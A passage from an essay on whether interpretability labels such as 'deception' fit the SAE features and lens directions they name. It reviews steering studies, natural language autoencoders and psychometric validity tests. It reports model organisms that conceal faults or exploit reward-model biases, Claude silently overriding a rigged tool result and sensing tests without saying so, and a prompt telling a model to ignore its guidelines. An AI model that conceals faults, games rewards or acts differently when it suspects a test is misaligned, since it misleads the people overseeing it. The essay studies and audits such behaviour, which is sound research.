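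Šekrst also doubts the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to turn the small open model OLMo 2 into an assistant, but only 0.28 times per billion in a large collection of ordinary text similar to what the model was trained on earlier. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines. Changing the prompt therefore had much the same effect as Berg's steering. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about consciousness, because both depend on training and on the wording of the question.

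Other writers have already built on the steering experiment, though no direct replication seems to have appeared. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes the result as "Self-reports that strengthen when deception is suppressed", which treats the label as an established fact. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* starts by assuming that the denials may be roleplay, and extends this to Claude. It calls models' claims of experience honest because they are more frequent "when the machinery of deception is turned off". The essay acknowledges that nobody suppressed a deception feature in Claude, and proposes that Anthropic try it. Without better evidence about the features, the same result in Claude would raise the same questions.

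### Keeping a secret key

Lim and colleagues had the most success with steering, using the small model Qwen3-4B. They used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to approximate the computation of a layer's neurons rather than reconstruct a single set of activations. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

Each of their 100 prompts gave the model a random key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model didn't reveal the key. When they lowered the ten features that occurred most often in these prompts, the model revealed the key every time. But a model that answers "I can't share that" has followed an instruction without misleading anyone, which most people would call discretion.

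The labels fit this description better than they fit deception. Of the 112 features the researchers list as deception-related, only two have the word "deception" in their labels, and neither is among the ten. About a quarter are labelled "secret", and nine have labels about *revealing* things, such as "disclosure". The list also has fewer than 112 distinct features, because entry 95840 appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality", and two other entries appear twice.

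A likely explanation is that lowering the features stopped the model from taking in the instruction. The researchers found these features by tracing the influence of words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt through the network. Without the information that the key is secret, the model gives it to a user who asks for it.

Steering in the other direction worked badly. Raising the ten features made the model withhold the key in 21 per cent of the cases where it had been revealing it. But in half the cases where the model had been withholding the key, raising them made it reveal it. The size of the push may be partly to blame. If a feature's normal strength is x, the researchers changed it to

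x + 5x = 6x

when raising it, and to

x − 5x = −4x

when lowering it, although a transcoder feature normally can't go below zero. They tried no other strengths.

The same formula weakens the researchers' comparison with other features. The ten features had a significantly larger effect than 100 groups of ten drawn at random from the rest of the list. But a feature that isn't active on a prompt has x = 0, so the formula leaves it at zero. The ten were the features most often active on these prompts, so the other groups would often have received a weaker push or none. The researchers had also chosen every feature on the list because steering it had flipped an answer, so the comparison can't show what unrelated features would do.

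They then picked two of the ten, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Lowering only these two still made the model reveal every key it had been withholding. Lowering two of the other eight features instead made it reveal 45.8 per cent of the keys, on average across the 28 possible pairs. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this result, but ranking the 29 pairs can't give a p-value below about 0.03, because if all the pairs were equally effective, each would have a 1 in 29 chance of coming first.

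### Concealing and confessing

Researchers can also start from the behaviour and name the features afterwards. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* does this with a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately gave a fault in order to study it. The paper compares 3,573 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair concealed the fault and the other confessed it. After a correction for the number of features tested, 43 features were more active when the model concealed the fault.

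None of the four features that the post examines most closely looks like a feature for deception in general. One is active in replies that praise the user and change the subject. Another is active in boilerplate where the model describes itself. A third hardly responds to the difference in the original model and seems to have acquired its role during the deceptive training. The fourth responds in opposite directions in the original and trained models, so a label based on one model would be wrong for the other. This evidence shows when the features are active, but not that any of them causes the concealment.

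The boilerplate feature shows how a result like Berg's could arise. An automated labeller given mostly concealing responses might well label the feature "concealment". Suppose someone then turned the feature down in an ordinary chat model and asked whether the model was conscious. If the feature helps produce stock phrases like "as an AI language model", the usual disclaimer might disappear, and anyone who trusted the label would think the model had stopped hiding something.

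## Can the model supply the right words itself?

Two methods from 2026 work without a feature's top passages or a list of labelled features. One trains a copy of the model to describe its activations in sentences. The other calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the sentence-writing method at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation h, in a place where its prompt would normally have a token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ.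 Training adjusts both models to make one quantity small on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is an SAE's reconstruction error, with English text in place of the sparse code. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to h. The trained pairs captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

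The loss doesn't depend on what the words mean, so good reconstruction alone isn't enough reason to trust the text. If the verbalizer in a pair of models that works well started writing "Korean" wherever it used to write "Russian" and vice versa, and the reconstructor reversed the switch, every ĥ and the loss would stay the same. The same is true of any scrambling of the text that the reconstructor can undo. Something similar happened in early experiments, where some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

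The text stayed in English mainly because of a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the lists. This step alone captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. During the main training, a penalty limited how far the verbalizer's writing could drift.

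The words therefore get their meaning from their history, much as speakers in Kripke's account inherit a name from earlier speakers. Their meaning could also shift without anyone intending it, as the meaning of "Madagascar" did. The lists were guesses about what a model might be thinking, made by another model that was given the text but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

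To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the verbalizer's text, shuffled its points or translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the text's exact wording and order can't carry much information. If the verbalizer consistently swapped "Russian" and "Korean", the swap might survive translation, but it would show up in tests with known answers. The researchers ran five sets of these tests, and the verbalizer's scores on all five improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one set, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

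### Plausible but false

Even when the words have their ordinary meanings, the sentences can be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer wrote that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that the verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved.

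A false sentence can improve the score. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation h has two numbers, the first for how much a passage concerns Korean history and the second for how much it concerns books, and that h = (3, 0). From the true sentence "This is about Korean history", the reconstructor produces (2, 0), for a squared error of 1. If the verbalizer adds the false sentence "It cites the Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the reconstructor produces (2.8, 0.4), and the squared error falls to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The error falls because the made-up citation makes the passage sound more like Korean history, which is what the activation mostly records.

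The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one, and losing a false claim related to the passage did more damage than losing an unrelated false one. These differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims, but two rules of thumb were more useful. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once.

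All of this concerns claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. Researchers mostly want to know what the model is thinking, and they have no text to check those claims against. Repetition may also be weaker evidence for claims of this kind. If the verbalizer tends to describe a certain kind of activation as suspicion, it will probably do so at the next token too, just as the laboratories that repeated Blondlot's procedure repeated his mistake.

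The verbalizer might also draw on its own knowledge. In one test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this behavior without seeing the training data, and some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study. SAE features didn't reliably help, because they showed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea behind them. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions may have come partly from what it had learned about the study in training instead of from the activation. Such descriptions can still give an auditor a useful lead, but they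 are weaker evidence of what the activation represents.

### Checking the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers treated the verbalizer's text as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's text had suggested long before the answer that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. This is strong confirmation because the training data exist independently of the verbalizer.

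In another case, a user asked Claude to work out a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on that. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

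They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91", active on the original question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", active on the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't test whether "deception" is the right word.

The researchers also tried steering Claude by editing the verbalizer's text. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations to Claude's own. About half the time, Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This could simply mean that adding a direction for "mouse" makes the model write "mouse".

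A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the text to say that even numbers were penalized, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit didn't name any number for Claude to repeat. But the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour through the public version of the model.

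The claim that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so was the hardest to check, because no record of its beliefs exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. These differences should affect whether Claude believes it is being tested, and signs of that belief in the verbalizer's text became more or less common as expected. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never mentioned being tested.

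The same measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer can therefore confuse the topic of a conversation with the model's own situation. A feature labelled "deception" has the same ambiguity.

### The words an activation favours

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single tokens rather than sentences, so it can't introduce made-up details in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output at some point, not necessarily next.

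Suppose researchers nudge an activation h in one of the middle layers and record how the activations in the last layer change, both at that token and at later ones. For very small nudges, the change is proportional to the nudge. The table of proportions, with one entry for each pair of numbers, is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand passages to get a single table, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of a word t is then

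score(t) = uₜ · (J h)

where uₜ is the list of numbers that the model uses to score t as its next token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the middle layer as if it were the last one.

Averaging across passages separates a general tendency to produce a word from what the model is about to say in one passage. Suppose a nudge raises the score of "spider" by 0.6 after one passage, 0.5 after a second and 0.1 after a third. It raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 after the first passage, which asks how many legs the animal has, and not at all after the others. "Eight" has the larger increase in the first passage, but the average increase is 0.4 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight".

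Similarly, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens's list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's "spider" direction with its "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time.

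The lens assigns each direction a word based on the direction's average effect on the output, so nobody has to guess a label from passages. This effectively builds in the output claim. But the lens doesn't guarantee the input claim or show what the model is using the direction for in a particular case.

### Swapping Spanish for French

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and then carried out various tasks. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the activations extended along the "Spanish" and "French" directions, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone:

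| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

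The model could still write Spanish and detect that the French sentence didn't belong. Only its explicit answers about the language, and the inferences based on them, had changed. The same pattern held across eight passages.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's list about equally often in every kind of task, including those where swapping it made no difference, so finding a word there is not evidence that the model is using it for the task. Calling the "Spanish" direction "the model's representation of the passage's language" would also be wrong, because something else in the model keeps the writing in Spanish. A model could have a similar division for deception, with one part that lets it discuss a lie and another that produces the lie.

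Sometimes the right word is missing from the list. When the model wrapped lines of text at a regular width, it had to track their length, but no numbers appeared in the list. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

### Spurious words

The lens can only list single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The lens's list, like a list of active SAE features, also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Some lists make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers most of them look like noise.

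Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. The method also uses a change to the calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, and a final filter removes spurious words. In their tests, the new lens found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

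Those tests are the important evidence, because a filter can make a list look sensible without making it accurate. If a model represents something people have no word for, the best available description may look like noise, and removing it would leave the list incomplete.

How well the lens works also depends on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure, even after the sample grew from 30 to 150 passages. GPT-2 is small and old, and it may have few hidden reasoning steps to find. A team under Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the larger open model Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the main results, including some with words in different languages, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better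 than swapping the step, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

### A workspace in the brain

Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of points one can reach by adding up a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. They argue that the J-space works as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness.

According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without our awareness, for instance to recognise faces or keep us upright. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. People can then talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the paper, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache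 and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate responses. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace.

A second commentary comes from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who wrote it for Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Butlin and colleagues describe the role that the theory defines with four conditions:

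- The system has specialised modules that work in parallel.
- They share a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck.
- The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
- What enters the workspace next depends partly on what is already there.

### What the J-space does

The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations but strongly influences what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for various concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the direction's variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice using either part at equal strength. The inside part brought the new choice into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of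 trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

Many processes can also use the same contents. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over a wider range of concepts and questions, this kind of swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had barely appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, the model could still write fluently and classify text, but it lost most of its ability to reason through several steps without writing them down.

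Other parts of the role are missing or uncertain. In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that the first draft of the paper had no evidence of this in the model, and suggested testing it with ambiguous stimuli. The researchers later blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other. This is a success for Dehaene and Naccache's theory, because they had asked for this kind of evidence before seeing it. But the whole activation jumped, including the large part outside the J-space. The result therefore shows that the model settles on one interpretation, but is weaker evidence that it does so through entry into a workspace.

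The model's capacity is difficult to compare with human working memory. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were present at a time across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache give three or four items as the usual estimate for human working memory. Butlin and colleagues warn that the model's true number could be higher, because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name.

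The clearest difference is recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep the contents of the brain's workspace active, but in a language model each token's activations pass through the layers only once. Successive layers might play the same role as successive moments in the brain, and the model can also read back what it has written. Dehaene and Naccache accept both points but still consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found no evidence of separate modules, and without them it isn't clear what would make a broadcast global.

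### What the commentators conclude

Dehaene and Naccache, the most enthusiastic, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and say that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing. But they urge caution about comparisons with the human mind, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Their judgement is worth taking seriously because they know the theory well, though they also have an interest in its success.

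The Eleos group accept the name "global workspace" but don't think the case for one is conclusive. They think the paper gives strong evidence for a *set* of representations that the model can report and reason with, but only suggestive evidence that these form a unified *stream*, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next. Even a unified stream would not be enough for the kind of workspace the theory describes. They regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the inner workings of language models, but remain highly uncertain whether these models have any experiences.

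Nanda judges the discovery separately from its name. Nanda is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" where they store the intermediate steps of a computation, and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. But Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. Nanda has no strong opinion on whether the space is really like a global workspace, and finds this the least interesting of the paper's claims.

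### Is near enough good enough?

Lewis allowed a theoretical term to name something that fills its role imperfectly, if it comes near enough. Whether the J-space comes near enough depends on which role people have in mind. Gurnee and colleagues require representations that the model can report, control on request, reason with and use flexibly, and that it doesn't need for routine processing. The J-space meets all five criteria reasonably well. They found it by looking for representations the model can report, so only the other four properties are discoveries, but the search didn't guarantee them. If the role also includes modules and recurrent loops, the J-space doesn't fill it.

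It is also unclear exactly what "global workspace" refers to. The J-space is an approximation built from the model's vocabulary, and the J++ lens produces a slightly different one. Butlin and colleagues use "W-space" for the workspace that the J-space may be approximating. If that workspace exists, "global workspace" refers to the W-space, and the J-space is only the best current approximation of it. If the model instead uses unrelated mechanisms to make different concepts reportable, the name covers several things, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

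The name also encourages readers to draw conclusions about experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, begins with the reader's posture and breathing and goes on to the thoughts that people can consciously access. The paper it summarizes takes no position on whether models have experiences, and one of its experiments supports that caution. When the researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions doesn't show that the researchers had switched off something those descriptions reported.

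"J-space" is a neutral name of the kind McDermott recommended, and all these results can be stated with it. Calling it a global workspace is reasonable as a claim about reporting and reasoning, because there is direct evidence for both. The name "global workspace" may also suggest modules, recurrent loops or consciousness, but each of those needs separate evidence.

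## How should a label be tested?

Psychologists have had this problem with names for much longer. An anxiety questionnaire scores everyone who fills it in, but its title doesn't show that the score measures anxiety, and nobody can look inside a person to check. In the 1950s psychologists worked out what evidence would justify such a title. Most of their advice applies to features too, but interpretability researchers have used little of it. Of the studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate, eleven score labels by how well a language model can predict activations from them, and only three by intervening on the model.

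### A network of predictions

An employer who hires people based on a test of their skill with blocks can check the test by seeing whether high scorers do good work. A test of anxiety can't be checked this way, because every other sign of anxiety, from sweating to a psychiatrist's opinion, may be as fallible as the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called attributes like anxiety "constructs". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the attribute it is named after.

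Cronbach and Meehl held that an attribute gets its meaning from the laws that link it to other attributes and to things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. Lewis later gave a similar account of theoretical terms, though Cronbach and Meehl expected the network to be vague and full of gaps. A test deserves its name if its scores behave as the network predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Ambition would explain this as well as anxiety would. They then add that the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so the weak correlation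 counts against the idea that this test measures ambition.

Correct predictions support a label more when they differ from each other. Psychologists developed one personality scale on psychiatric patients with antisocial behaviour. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician familiar with the scale would have guessed both results. By this standard, a feature's activity on another story about a swindler adds very little support for the label "deception".

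Cronbach and Meehl also argue that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same scores may justify one inference but not another, much as a feature can satisfy the input claim but fail the mechanism claim. People also have to agree on the network of theoretical claims that defines a term. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can convince one of them that a test is valid and the other that it isn't.

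### Several traits, several methods

A score depends partly on the attribute and partly on the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method, which is part of discriminant validity. A discriminant test checks that a measure does not respond to things that only resemble its target.

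In one of their examples, a 1934 study measured schoolchildren's honesty and other traits by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of honesty correlated only 0.12, but the classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy and 0.78 with those of "school drive". The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child, but someone who saw only the ratings could easily have concluded that they measured honesty well.

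A test can also fail because its results correlate too strongly with those of a test meant to measure something else. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the parts of an ordinary mental test that used the same kind of task. Campbell and Fiske call this the classic case of invalidation by high correlations. The five coffee features of Ronge and colleagues failed a similar check.

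*Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features against standards from several sciences, uses "deception" as an example. It notes that researchers rarely check whether such a feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. It also sets out a matrix for comparing two SAE seeds, trained classifiers and the model's weights, but fills in only the comparison between seeds. This slightly understates the available evidence, because Liu and Deng predicted the effects of features from weights and checked the predictions by removing the features, although they weren't testing English labels.

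### Does the attribute cause the reading?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that psychologists have made validity too complicated. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. They treat correlations with other attributes as irrelevant to validity and recommend that researchers study how the attribute produces the score.

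This stricter definition excludes cases that might pass a test based on a network of predictions. Phlogiston had a place in a network of laws, and many of their predictions came true, but no instrument could measure phlogiston because it didn't exist. But the definition doesn't tell researchers how to find out whether an attribute exists, so in practice they would have to gather much of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommend.

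Discriminant tests are the most useful for an input claim. The writer of the test texts knows which ones contain a lie and can add or remove lies at will, so the attribute certainly exists. The doubt is whether the feature responds to that attribute or to something that usually comes with it.

An output claim treats the feature as a cause rather than an effect, so changing the feature should change the behaviour. Testing this is more like testing a drug than reading a thermometer. A network of predictions suits the task well if it covers what should change, what should stay the same, and at which strengths of intervention.

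A mechanism claim concerns a state of the model that nobody observes directly, so a feature could meet many predictions just by accompanying that state. Borsboom's conditions are the right minimum for such a claim, but they aren't enough. A feature could be a valid measure of lying without helping to produce lies, just as a smoke alarm is a valid measure of smoke but doesn't start fires. Such a feature might be enough for someone who only wants to monitor a model.

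### State the claim and its rivals first

Before looking at any activations, a researcher should write down what the label means and what else might explain the same evidence. For entry 7051, the claim might be that it is active whenever a character tells a lie, whether or not the text mentions lying. Alternatively, it might respond to words such as "fraud" and "pretended", the topic of crime, or the style of detective fiction.

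Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, did this for features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. The usual way to find them is to compare text in which a model reasons step by step with text in which it doesn't, and keep the features that differ most. But step-by-step reasoning is also full of words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

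- It is active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It doesn't respond to other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activity hardly changes when someone rewords the reasoning without altering the logic.

They also explain why the rival is likely to win. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text has a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", along one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text, and this part also has a typical length of 1, spread evenly over n other directions. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of

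1/√n

Even if the dictionary has a perfect entry for every direction, the sparsity penalty λ lowers each strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue drops from 1 to 0.8. If n is 4, the other strengths are typically about 0.5, so most stay nonzero. If n is 400, they are about 0.05, and nearly all become zero. The same may well happen with deception, because there are many ways to lie but stories about lying keep using the same words. Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, and it leaves out how SAEs learn.

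### Write fresh text that separates them

The invented example below shows what the usual comparison can miss. A researcher writes 100 texts of each of four kinds and counts how many activate a "deception" feature:

| | Uses words of deceit | Doesn't use them |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody lies | 92 | 8 |
| Nobody lies | 88 | 3 |

A lie can contain no words about deceit, as in a false alibi that nobody comments on, and an honest text can contain such words, as in an accountant's accurate report of a fraud.

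Someone who compared only lies that use the words with honest texts that don't would find 92 against 3, and the label would look excellent. The full table separates the two explanations. The effect of vocabulary is the average difference that the words make, with lying held constant:

½ × [(92 − 8) + (88 − 3)] = 84.5 points

The effect of lying is the average difference that a lie makes, with vocabulary held constant:

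½ × [(92 − 88) + (8 − 3)] = 4.5 points

The two effects add up to the original gap of 89 points, so the simple comparison counted both as the effect of lying. With 100 texts of each kind, the margin of error on the effect of lying is about 5 points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

Collecting more ordinary text wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of the lies in a large collection come with words of deceit, but only 5 per cent of the honest texts do. The feature would then be active on about 84 per cent of the lies and 7 per cent of the honest texts, and a larger sample would only make these figures more precise. The researcher has to write or search for the uncommon combinations, which are lies without words of deceit and honest texts with them.

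Another possible explanation for the 8 in the table is that the model didn't notice those lies. The researcher can check by asking the model whether anyone in each text is lying. If it usually answers correctly, it has the information, but this feature doesn't carry it. The texts in the table also test only whether the feature responds to other people's lies. To test whether it responds to the model's own lies, the researcher would have to use the model's own answers as the texts.

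Ma and colleagues tested the equivalent of the two missing cells for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that differed most between text with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers judged each feature by the most effective of several ways of inserting the words.

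For the features that passed, a language model proposed what each one might be detecting and wrote counterexamples, such as a complaint that began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". The model also reworded passages of real reasoning until the feature stopped responding. None of the features the researchers examined met all three conditions.

This is strong evidence against the method of finding such features, but it makes individual labels look worse than it should. A language model that keeps searching for counterexamples will probably find some for almost any label, even a good one. Such a search is best used to discover rival explanations. To measure how much a rival matters, researchers need a fixed number of new texts and a count like the one in the table.

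Researchers can also test a label against negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that such examples refute labels more effectively. Automated labels tend to be too broad, and random negatives seldom reveal this. For example, if a feature responds only to coffee, comparisons with sentences about tax law would not show that the label "references to drinks" is too broad.

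### Count the misses

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured, without using labels, how often features fail to activate on texts where they should. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million entries, 1,347 features had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, but 82 of those features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were good enough, people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent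 of the real activating texts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million, as one would expect from feature absorption.

About 6 per cent of the well-labelled features failed to respond to at least half of the texts they should have responded to. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the texts. In the largest dictionaries, they excluded 79 per cent of the features. A feature for something the model seldom does would probably have been excluded.

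But high sensitivity doesn't support a label. In the invented example, nearly all the texts that activate the feature contain words about deceit. A language model that writes similar texts will use those words again, so the feature will score around 0.9, even though it misses 92 of the 100 lies that don't contain such words.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, started from the label instead. They tested a thousand features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B on four measures, each of which has a maximum of 1. The table gives the averages for their own labels in an SAE with about 16,000 entries, and for the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website, in one with about 65,000:

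| Measure | What it captures | Own labels, smaller SAE | Public labels, larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | whether real texts that fit the label activate it more than real texts that don't | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Purity | whether the texts that activate it most all fit the label | 0.69 | 0.56 |
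| Faithfulness | whether steering with it produces more text that fits the label | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Clarity is |2P − 1|, where P is the chance that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. A clarity score of 0.57 means P is about 0.79, and a score of 0.29 means P is about 0.65. Guessing would give a P of 0.5.

One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". The label scores well on purity because the texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt". It scores badly on clarity because a language model given the label writes about belts that people wear. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have called the label good or bad, depending on which one they chose.

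Even measuring clarity might not reveal that the "deception" feature in the invented example is mislabeled. A language model told to write about lying will probably use words like "lied", so the researcher has to ask for examples of lying that don't contain such words.
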